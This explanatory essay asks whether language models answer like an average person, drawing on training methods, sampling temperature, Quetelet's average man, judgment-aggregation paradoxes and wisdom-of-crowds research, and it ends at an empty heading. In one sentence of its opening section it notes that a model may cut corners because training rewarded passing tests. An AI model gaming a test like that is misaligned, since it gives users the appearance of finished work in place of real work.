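# Whether language models behave like the average person: the wisdom-of-crowds analogy and its limits

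## The claim, and how a language model learns from many writers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, given the words so far. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, most of it from the web, and then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Because the writing comes from so many people, people often compare the model to a crowd. On this view, it answers a question roughly as people in general would.

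Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the AI company OpenAI, gave a well-known version of this idea in November 2024. In a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his weblog, Karpathy advised people to think of asking an AI as "asking the average data labeler". A data labeler is someone whom an AI company pays to write or grade example answers. When someone suggested asking an AI how to run the government, Karpathy replied that the answer would come from "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler". In follow-up posts, which appear in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*, he compared this to paying "Mary from Ohio" $10 to answer the question, with half an hour for research and a 100-page company manual on how to answer. The remark can be read as praise or complaint, and one blogger who liked it reposted it under the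 title *Wisdom of the crowds, or lowest common denominator?* (2024).

### Three claims in one

The popular idea combines three separate claims. The typicality claim is that a model returns the typical response in its training text. The accuracy claim is that a model is therefore right where crowds are right. The conduct claim is that, for the same reason, a model behaves as an ordinary person would, which includes simplifying hard questions and stopping before a long job is finished.

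None of these implies another by itself. A model that gives the typical answer is accurate only when that answer is correct, as it is for the capital of France but not for a misconception that most writers share. Jim Waldo and Soline Boussard of Harvard stressed this limit in the work covered by The Decoder's *LLMs are 'consensus machines' similar to crowdsourcing, Harvard study finds*. Accuracy doesn't show typicality either, since a pocket calculator gets 347 × 28 right but doesn't resemble a person.

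To infer from a model's typical writing that it also behaves like a typical person, we have to assume that people's working habits leave traces in what they write, and that the model learns those habits along with the words. But published text is an incomplete record of how people work. A recipe lists every step, even if the cook who wrote it skips some at home. Corner-cutting by a model isn't reliable evidence that it learned the habit from people either, since it may cut corners merely because its training rewarded passing a test.

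Matching a crowd's accuracy can conflict with behaving like its ordinary member. When a crowd does well, its pooled judgement is more accurate than most of the individual judgements in it, so a model that matched the pooled judgement would judge better than the ordinary member does.

### Pretraining

How true each claim is depends on how the models learn. They learn from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the web pages the non-profit Allen Institute for AI gathered for its OLMo 2 model contain 3.32 trillion words, or 3.71 trillion tokens.

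Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then looks at the token that did come next and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

loss = −ln p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average loss over trillions of tokens.

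With this objective, pretraining aims at a spread of answers, the learned distribution, rather than a single answer, which talk of averages tends to miss. If the words "my favourite pet is my" continue in the training text with "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 30% and "parrot" 10%, a model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of about 0.90. A model that gives 98% to "dog" and 1% to each of the others has an average loss of about 1.85, because its loss is high whenever the text says "cat" or "parrot". The model that reproduces the proportions, including the minority answers, has the lowest loss. Real models only approximate this, since most long passages occur once and the model has to generalize from similar ones.

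The distribution is also conditional on the text so far. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, to an author who can write many characters. To continue a speech by Barack Obama well, the model has to represent how Obama speaks, and to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, it has to represent how multiplication works. A prompt thus picks out part of the population of writers. The likely continuation of a physics paper is what physicists would write, while a forum quarrel is likely to continue as a quarrel. "The typical response of the training text" therefore has a definite meaning only for a given preceding text.

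Most leading developers say little about whose writing their models learn from, but the Allen Institute publishes its data. Its OLMo 2 model learned from about 3.9 trillion tokens, more than 95% of them from the web, including 2.95 billion web pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor's mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. Such a collection gives heavy weight to people who publish a great deal and leaves out those who publish nothing.

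Olmo 3's training data also differs from a plain sample of the web. The Olmo 3 team removed duplicates, so a page with a thousand copies may count only once. It also repeated documents that scored well on quality. The team then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, in a step it calls midtraining, with many maths and code problems, instructions and examples of written reasoning. So even the base model had learned from material chosen to make it good at particular tasks.

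### From probabilities to an answer

To produce a reply, a program has to turn the model's learned probabilities into text, usually by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

Temperature, written T, changes the odds before each draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

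new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

In the pet example, a temperature of 0.5 means squaring each probability, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 0.46, so the new probability of "dog" is 0.36/0.46, or 78%. Other temperatures give the following rounded figures.

| Temperature | dog | cat | parrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.3% | 33.4% | 19.3% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% |
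| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At temperature 1, a thousand runs would roughly reproduce the spread in the training text. Near zero, almost every run would end in "dog". The same model can therefore look like a varied population or a single conventional person, depending on a setting that is part of the product rather than something the model learned. Lin (2026) objects to the phrase "the average of the internet" for this reason in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. The setting also applies to each token separately, so choosing the most likely token every time may not produce the most likely complete answer.

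### Post-training

A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper does, instead of an answer. Post-training, which covers all later training and usually has several stages, turns it into a model that replies.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers written by the labelers Karpathy describes, with the same kind of next-token loss as before. According to The Decoder, he gave the example of a request for the top ten sights in Amsterdam, for which the model produces the kind of list that labelers wrote for similar requests. Labelers only need to answer enough questions for the model to learn their style. They also follow company instructions. Karpathy said that assistants call something "a debated question" because the company tells its labelers to use such words to stay neutral. Many labelers are specialists, such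 as the physicians who write the medical answers. Karpathy expected the result to be better than what an average internet user would write, so by "average" he did not mean the average person.

Training on human preferences comes next. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the fine-tuned model generates several responses to a prompt, and people rank or compare them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response people prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. A common form of the objective is

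maximize: average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets how much that movement costs. A comparison registers only that answer A beat answer B, and not by how much. The judge may also be another language model, in which case its biases can pass into the new one.

Preference training already makes a model's answers depend less on what people write. Choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing one, so a rater can reward an answer they couldn't have written. The textbook's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose responses people preferred to those of much larger base models trained on web text but not on human preferences.

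In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a newer stage of training, the model attempts problems and a program, rather than a person, checks each answer. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it can run the code against tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, called this the major new stage of that year and credited it with most of the year's progress in capability. He wrote that checkable rewards could support much longer training runs than fine-tuning and preference training.

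The open models support his point about the length. The first Olmo 3 reasoning model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation. Pretraining and midtraining took about 47 of those days, and the final run, which trained the model on rewards, took about five. After the release, the team continued that last run for another 21 days on fewer processors and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

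### Written reasoning

As models have been trained on checkable results, they have also come to write out intermediate steps, often at length, before the final reply. They still do this by ordinary next-token prediction. Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one, so it can use a partial result later. To calculate 347 × 28, a model can write that 347 × 20 is 6,940 and 347 × 8 is 2,776, then add them to get 9,716. Without these steps, it would have to produce the first digit of the answer straight away.

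Prompts and example answers can both elicit such steps, but rewarding correct results shapes them without anyone having to demonstrate the best approach. Karpathy argued that nobody knew what the ideal reasoning looked like for a language model, and that the model had to find what worked by trial and error. The strategies that emerged included breaking a problem into smaller calculations and going back over earlier work. Willison (2025) traces the practice to OpenAI's o1 models of September 2024 and reports that models from nearly every major laboratory used it by the end of 2025.

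The effect is large on some tests and absent on others. On the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, Ettinger and colleagues report scores of 0.9% for the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 assistant and 78.1% for Olmo 3.1 with written reasoning. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the newer model scored slightly lower, at 30.9% against 37.2%. The two models also differ in their pretraining data and midtraining, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one stage. But both models learned mostly from the web, and the gap between their AIME scores makes it hard to regard either score as a property of "the internet".

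### Two sayings, two populations

Karpathy's average labeler and "the average of the internet" refer to different groups of people, though they are often treated as the same idea. Many millions of internet writers supply the text for pretraining. They write for their own purposes, and most do not know that a model will learn from them. The labelers used in post-training are a much smaller, paid workforce that includes some experts and follows a manual. An answer typical of labelers may be quite untypical of the web, such as the cautious phrase about "a debated question".

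The later population does not simply replace the earlier one. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as selecting and refining one character, the Assistant, from the many that a base model can simulate, with traces of the others remaining. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, why humans crave sugar, it wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Nothing obvious in post-training would reward a program for claiming a body, so the wording more likely came from the human writing the base model learned from. This gives the conduct claim some support, since it suggests that human traits can carry over without anyone intending it. The support is limited because the example shows a turn of phrase rather than a working habit, a character refined to be helpful need not be an average one, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account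 explains.

The labeler's share may also be shrinking. Some of what Olmo 3 imitated in fine-tuning was synthetic, with examples of reasoning produced by programs rather than people. In December 2025, Karpathy listed the imitation of humanity's text, rewards in maths puzzles, and upvotes on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare models' answers, as what shapes a language model. He did not list paid labelers. The site's visitors are a third population, distinct from the labelers and the people who wrote the web's text, while rewards for maths puzzles with an answer key don't depend on any population's judgments.

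## What "average" can mean

Suppose 100 people guess how many sweets a jar holds. Forty say 100, 25 say 150, 20 say 200, 10 say 500 and 5 say 2,000. The mean, the total of the guesses divided by the number of people, is 26,750/100, or 267.5. The median, the middle guess when all the guesses are sorted by size, is 150. The mode, the most common guess, is 100. A person picked at random could give any of the five answers, with a 40% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of 2,000.

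Nobody guessed the mean, 267.5, and 85 of the 100 people guessed lower. The five very high guesses raise the mean but don't affect the mode, and the median would still be 150 if they were ten times higher.

Each of these averages is the best single prediction of a random person's guess under a different penalty for error. The mode is exactly right most often, the median has the smallest average absolute error, and the mean has the smallest average squared error. A program trained to output one number with the smallest squared error would therefore learn to output the mean, 267.5. The pretraining loss instead rewards a model for reproducing the proportions of the different guesses, so it doesn't push the model to merge them into one.

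A model that had learned these frequencies exactly would answer 100 almost every time at a temperature near zero. At temperature 1 it would answer 2,000 about one time in twenty. It would not answer 267.5 at any temperature, because that answer has zero probability. Estimating the mean would require averaging many of the model's answers, and the result would depend on the temperature.

| Answer | Temperature 1 (same as the people) | Temperature 0.5 | Near zero |
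|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 58.2% | almost 100% |
| 150 | 25% | 22.7% | almost 0% |
| 200 | 20% | 14.5% | almost 0% |
| 500 | 10% | 3.6% | almost 0% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 0.9% | almost 0% |
| Mean of many answers | 267.5 | 157.7 | 100 |

Many questions don't have numerical answers. If people are asked to name the capital of Australia, "Canberra" and "Sydney" have no mean or median, so the average answer could only be the most common one or that of a random person. Even the most common answer is of little use for essays, since hardly any two people write the same one. An essay can be average only in the sense that it shares its opinions, structure or phrasing with many others.

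### The distribution and the sample

Lin objects to the phrase "the average of the internet" but grants that it is partly true, since pretraining gives common patterns a high probability. Still, people who conclude from a series of bland answers that the model has learned only an average are judging the whole learned distribution by samples drawn under one set of conditions.

According to Lin, blandness usually comes from companies' product choices. They set a low temperature, place the same cautious instructions before every conversation, and train the model in ways that favour generic phrasing. Lin suggests varying the prompts and sampling settings to see what changes. Lin gives the example of Bennett Miller's exhibition made with DALL·E, an image generator. Miller produced more than 100,000 pictures and showed about 20, so how unusual the exhibition was depended on which pictures he selected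 from the variety the program produced.

The argument works well for a base model, but the choices on Lin's list differ in whether they change the learned distribution. Changing the temperature or the instructions doesn't, but post-training does because it alters the weights, as Lin points out elsewhere in the same article. If post-training has cut the probability of "2,000" from 5% to one in a million, sampling at temperature 1 will almost never produce that answer. So an assistant's sameness can come from what it has learned, even though learning from the web did not make it inevitable.

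Post-training may also make a model's answers match less closely the distribution it can report for a population. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports this finding. For example, an assistant might state correctly that 5% of people guess 2,000 and still not give that answer 5% of the time.

### A person who is average in everything

"The average person" usually means someone who is typical in all respects at once. The idea goes back to Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century Belgian astronomer and statistician. *Adolphe Quetelet as Statistician* (Hankins, 1908) traces how it developed. In 1831 Quetelet compared his average man to a body's centre of gravity and called him "a fictitious being". By the mid-1840s he was treating the average man as a type from which real people deviate by accident.

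Quetelet's evidence included the chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers. They clustered around their mean in the same pattern as repeated, imprecise measurements of a single chest would. To Quetelet, the men looked like imperfect copies of one model soldier. He then extended the idea from bodies to moral and intellectual qualities.

The pattern on one measurement, however, doesn't show that anyone is near the centre on all of them, or even that such a person is possible. An early objection to Quetelet uses right-angled triangles to show that averaging each part separately can produce something that doesn't belong to the group. If one triangle has sides of 3, 4 and 5 and another has sides of 5, 12 and 13, the means of the matching sides are 4, 8 and 9. A triangle with those sides isn't right-angled, because 4² + 8² is 80 and 9² is 81.

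Even when traits can go together, the combination may be very rare. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, examined the measurements of 4,063 members of the United States Air Force's flying personnel. He chose ten measurements that are useful for designing clothes, although popular versions speak of pilots and cockpits, and he remarked that cockpit measurements would have served equally well. He counted a man as about average if he fell within roughly 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which included about a quarter to a third of the men on most measurements. He then went through the measurements one by one, each time removing everyone outside the band. The last column below, calculated from his figures, gives the number of men who would have remained if the ten measurements had been unrelated to one another.

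| Measurement added | Men still average on all so far | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hips | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Because large men tend to be large all over, far more men remained after the middle steps than would be expected by chance, but none were left at the end. Daniels looked at 100 further measurements of one of the last two men, and only 62 of the measurements fell within the middle 40% of the population.

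Opinions work the same way. If 80% of people agree on each of 20 unrelated questions, only about 1.2% of people (0.8²⁰) side with the majority every time. The average person disagrees with the majority on about four of the twenty. A model that always gave the most common answer would be more conventional than almost anyone, and in that sense unlike the average person. A model that answered like a randomly chosen person would give a few minority answers, as most people do.

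Conclusions about groups can also be wrong about individuals. The statistics magazine Significance reports an example from Rose, a critic of Quetelet. Within a group, fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are better typists, but a poor typist won't necessarily make fewer mistakes by speeding up.

### Majority answers that contradict one another

When questions are logically connected, someone who gives the majority answer to each may hold inconsistent views. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explain it with three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

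| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but by majority vote they hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. No judge accepts that combination, and the law rules it out.

In another of their cases, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these points, so all three vote against the purchase, even though two of the three accept each point. The majority's views on the three points therefore support a conclusion that nobody accepts.

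Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit prove that no rule for combining judgements can do all of the following: accept every set of consistent individual views, give everyone equal weight, treat every proposition alike, and always produce a complete and consistent result. They also describe a case in which majority voting gives consistent results. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every proposition, so this group does have a thoroughly average voter.

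The same paradox can arise in a language model that has learned the three judges' opinions and always gives the most likely answer. If someone asks it the three questions in separate conversations, it answers yes, yes and no, as the majority does. If the questions come one after another in the same conversation, the earlier answers affect the later ones. After a "yes" on the contract, only judges 1 and 3 fit the text so far. They disagree about the breach, so the model's next answer leaves only one judge who fits. The model then gives that judge's verdict on liability, which is consistent with its earlier answers. An ideal model would therefore contradict itself only across conversations, but a real model may also do so within one.

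### A repertoire of characters

The model stays consistent within a conversation because its probabilities are conditional on the text so far. The model could therefore be seen as a set of characters from which the text selects one, rather than as an average person.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, split equally among the three types, and trained a small language model on them without author labels. Of the articles the model then produced, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% were consistent with a type B author, and 36% could only have come from type O. If training had produced an average author, the model's articles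 would have mixed the two sets of beliefs throughout.

The model had also formed an internal record of the author's type. A simple statistical test on its internal state at the fifth statement identified the type with 98% accuracy. That is close to the best possible if the two sets of beliefs are equally large and do not overlap, because an ideal reader could then be misled only when a type O author happened to draw all five statements from one set, which occurs in about 2% of articles. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for type A articles, 89% of the articles it then wrote were of type A.

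The encyclopedia is artificial, but Andreas also cites evidence from real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit inside the model tracked whether a reviewer was pleased, and it predicted the simplified ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at its highest or lowest value, the model wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. If half of a product's buyers love it and half hate it, such a model can write either kind of review instead of averaging them into lukewarm approval.

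A prompt can have the same effect as changing the internal state directly. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model continued with the correct prediction that both would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was wrong. Andreas took the most likely token at every step, so chance did not produce the difference. The model's typical answer depended on the character.

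Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model trained on people who disagree to have its own belief about a disputed statement, because the beliefs belong to the authors it simulates. He also reports that the same version of GPT-3 wrote that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then that the mother always made it for them in childhood. So a model can stop simulating a coherent author within a few lines.

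Users rarely ask a chatbot to be anyone in particular. When they don't, it gives the typical answer of its default character, the Assistant that Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe, rather than the typical answer of the people who write on the web.

### What remains once the context is fixed

Conditioning still produces an average, but over a narrower group. Suppose 20 of the 100 people who guessed at the jar fill such jars for a living, and 15 of them said 200 and five said 150. If a prompt makes clear that the writer is one of these 20, a model that has learned the pattern gives 200 a probability of 75%. The most common answer has changed from 100 to 200, although the model and its training text are the same.

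The text so far usually leaves some doubt about the writer, and an ideal model deals with that doubt by averaging in an exact sense:

p(answer | text so far) = Σ p(writer type | text so far) × p(answer | writer type, text so far)

The sum covers every type of writer who might have produced the text. In Andreas's encyclopedia, the three types each start with a weight of one third. Suppose the belief sets are the same size and don't overlap. A first statement from set A rules out type B, and a type O author would have drawn from set A only half the time, so type A's weight rises to two thirds. After five statements from set A, it is about 97%.

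A model averages over people in a precise sense. It takes a weighted mean of their probabilities, not of their answers. If half of the likely writers would say "yes" and half would say "no", the model gives each word a probability of one half rather than producing a "maybe" that none of them would write. The averaging matters most when a prompt reveals little about its writer, and it matters less as the text grows and rules out more of the possible writers.

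The weights in that sum come from texts, however, and some people write more texts than others. Suppose each of the five people who guessed 2,000 publishes 40 posts about the jar, and everyone else publishes one. Of the resulting 295 posts, 200 (68%) give the answer as 2,000, although only 5% of the people guessed it. Removing duplicates, as the developers of Olmo 3 did, helps if the posts are copies but not if each is worded differently.

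The two populations also differ in other ways. One person may write as a doctor, an angry customer and the villain of a novel, and so count as three types of writer. Some text comes from programs and expresses nobody's view. People also leave out what they find too obvious or embarrassing to publish. Pollsters can count each respondent once and correct for groups they missed, but pretraining has no such step. Even a model that learned its texts perfectly could therefore misrepresent what most people think.

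## Why a crowd can be more accurate than its members

The accuracy claim depends on the wisdom of crowds, the finding that a combined estimate is often closer to the truth than most of the individual estimates. The combined estimate is more accurate because some of the members' mistakes cancel out, not because it contains information they lacked. The improvement therefore depends on which mistakes cancel.

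### Galton's ox

The classic example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England. Competitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, threw out 13 as defective or illegible, and sorted the remaining 787 guesses from lowest to highest. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) gave the median guess as 1,207 pounds and the true weight as 1,198, an error of 0.8%. He chose the median on democratic grounds, since a majority of competitors would reject any other figure as too high or too low.

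A reader asked for the mean as well, and Galton (1907) gave it as 1,197 pounds in a letter three weeks later. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went back to Galton's papers and found small errors in the published figures. The median was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197, so the mean was exactly right. About half of the competitors had missed by 35 pounds or more, and only one had guessed 1,197.

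The mean was exactly right partly by luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so the mean of 787 of them would typically miss by about two pounds even if the competitors' errors had been completely unrelated.

The crowd also knew something about cattle. F. H. Perry-Coste, who lived in Cornwall, where such contests were popular, objected that most entrants were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle, and that Galton had therefore measured expert rather than popular opinion. Galton replied that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were wildly wrong, but he admitted he had no facts to settle the matter. The contest is therefore weak evidence about crowds that know little of the subject.

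### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Each guess is the sum of three parts:

guess = truth + shared error + individual error

Individual errors make some people's guesses too high and others' too low, so they largely cancel in the mean. The error that everyone shares remains in full. If every competitor had forgotten that dressing removes the hide, and this had added 50 pounds to each guess, the mean of a million guesses would still be about 50 pounds too high.

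### Majority votes

When a question has only two possible answers, a majority vote can do the work of the mean. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, analysed this case in 1785. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, has two premises. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, which is greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability of a correct majority then rises as the group grows (counting odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For n voters it is

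P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right.

| Independent voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, we expect about 61 correct votes, give or take five. The majority is wrong only if there are 50 or fewer correct votes, which is rare. If the voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is rarely right. Voting magnifies whatever tendency the members have, so a large group whose members are each slightly worse than chance is almost always wrong.

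Independence is harder to satisfy. A secret ballot prevents voters from influencing one another, but they may still have heard the same witness or read the same newspaper. If the witness lied convincingly, many of them will make the same mistake.

Suppose that in 75% of trials the evidence is sound and each juror is right 70% of the time, while in the other 25% it is misleading and each juror is right only 30% of the time. Each juror is still right 60% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). But a jury of 101 now reaches the correct verdict in about 75% of trials instead of 98%, because it is nearly always right when the evidence is sound and nearly always wrong when it is misleading. Adding a million jurors would not raise its accuracy above 75%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that larger groups can be more reliable but never infallible, because even an enormous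 group is limited by the facts available to it.

### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

For numerical estimates, a short formula gives the cost of correlated errors. Suppose n people are equally good at estimating something. Their errors average zero and have variance s², and the errors of any two people have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the total error has n terms of s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

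variance of the mean = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second term vanishes but the first doesn't. With independent judges the variance would be s² divided by their number, so we can ask how many independent judges would do as well as this crowd:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

For example, suppose 100 people make individual errors that are typically 60 pounds. If the errors are unrelated, the mean typically misses by 6 pounds. If each pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.1, the variance of the mean is 3,600 × 0.109, or about 392, and the mean typically misses by about 20 pounds. That is about as accurate as the mean of nine people whose errors are unrelated.

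| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 10,000 people | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Even a small correlation between members' judgments can greatly reduce a crowd's accuracy. In the jury example, the correlation between any two jurors' being right is only 0.125.

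### The diversity theorem

Scott Page, who studies collective decisions, popularized a different way of describing the same effect in his book *The Difference* (2007). His diversity prediction theorem relates the error of a crowd's mean to the errors of its members:

(mean − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − mean)²

The squared error of a crowd's mean guess equals its members' average squared error minus their diversity, meaning the variance of their guesses. Diversity can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error.

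It is tempting to conclude that making a crowd more diverse makes it more accurate. The theorem can't support that conclusion, because it is an algebraic identity, true of any list of numbers whatever. Changing a guess usually changes both terms on the right, and the identity doesn't determine which will change more. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess:

| Guesses | Mean | Crowd's squared error | Average squared error | Diversity |
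|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 120 | 105 | 25 | 250 | 225 |
| 80 and 120 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 90 and 150 | 120 | 400 | 1,300 | 900 |

The other two pairs are both more diverse than the top pair, but the middle pair has a better mean and the bottom pair a much worse one. Page said in a lecture that a crowd goes badly wrong when its members are wrong on average and think alike. The bottom pair goes badly wrong even though its members don't think alike. But in a later book, Page warned against simply choosing the most diverse group, because its average error would have to be even higher.

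The theorem is still useful for bookkeeping, provided that we don't confuse spread with unrelated errors, since guesses can be widely spread and still nearly all too high. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, makes this distinction and uses "diversity" to mean weakly correlated errors, which make cancellation likely.

The theorem also does not imply that the mean is more accurate than most of the members. If the jar of sweets in the previous section holds 150, the mean guess of 267.5 is further from the truth than 85 of the 100 guesses. The mean's squared error is still far below the members' average squared error, but only because five people guessed 2,000.

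### Choosing how to combine the guesses

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students at ETH Zürich six questions about Swiss geography, immigration and crime. The mean was closer to the truth than an individual student's first guess in only 21.3% of cases. Most guesses were low and a few were enormous. For example, Switzerland had 198 murders in 2006, but the median guess was 170 and the mean was 838.

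The geometric mean did much better. It is the average of the logarithms of the guesses, converted back to an ordinary number, so the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100. This suits questions on which people get the order of magnitude wrong. For the murders it was 174, and across all the questions the average of the logarithms beat the individual guesses in 77.1% of cases. However, the geometric mean was still too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%, so the guesses shared an error that would not cancel out.

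The mean was the most accurate way to combine the guesses of Galton's crowd but the least accurate for the Zürich students. Anyone who chooses how to combine the guesses after learning the answer can therefore make a crowd look more accurate than it was.

### When people see one another's answers

The Zürich experiment was mainly designed to test what happens when people learn what others think. Students in groups of 12 sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. They were paid for accuracy. Between rounds they saw the group's mean, everyone's individual guesses, or nothing.

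Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing others' answers made the guesses converge without significantly reducing the error of the group's combined estimate. The truth also moved towards the edge of the group's range, so a range of guesses chosen to include it would have had to extend about one guess further at each end. The students also grew more confident. Someone consulting such a group could easily mistake close agreement among confident people for independent confirmation.

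The combined estimate did not get worse, despite the word "undermine" in the paper's title. By Page's identity, if diversity falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the members' average error must fall. So seeing other people's guesses made the students' own guesses more accurate on average, but did little to improve the crowd's estimate.

This helps explain a study that seems to contradict the Zürich result. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014), American students made estimates alone, discussed them online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and then estimated again. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 75% of the 16 questions. Students who worked alone throughout didn't improve on any. But these results are for individuals' estimates, which could become more accurate in Zürich too. The American students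 could also exchange reasons, so someone who knew a relevant fact could share it.

There is no general answer to whether a crowd's members should talk to each other, because the effect depends partly on who influences whom. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Whether influence made the group more accurate depended on how far it was concentrated in a few people, in combination with how the group's first estimates were distributed.

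### The crowd within one person

A person can even gain a little accuracy by averaging their own guesses at the same question. Vul and Pashler (2008) provided some of the early evidence for this. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, describe the benefit as similar to that of averaging different people's guesses, but smaller.

The blogger Scott Alexander asked about 6,900 readers for the distance from Paris to Moscow, which is about 2,487 km, and later asked them for a second guess. He describes the results in Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*. The typical first guess was off by 918 km. Averaging the guesses of two different people reduced the error to 714 km, but averaging one person's two guesses reduced it only to 916 km. Without the most absurd answers, the gain from a second guess was 13 km, and with the geometric mean it disappeared.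 This one survey question is therefore weak evidence that a second guess from the same person helps, but the advantage of asking a second person instead is much clearer.

Better evidence comes from a Dutch casino that ran a yearly contest to guess the number of objects in a glass container. Several hundred thousand people took part, some more than once. According to Alexander's account of van Dolder and van den Assem's analysis, averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be about as accurate as averaging one guess each from two people.

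The correlation formula explains this limit. If different people's errors are unrelated, a limit of two corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between one person's own errors. These errors are correlated because each new guess draws on the same memories and misconceptions. When people waited longer between guesses, the correlation was lower, so averaging helped more.

### How large the advantage is

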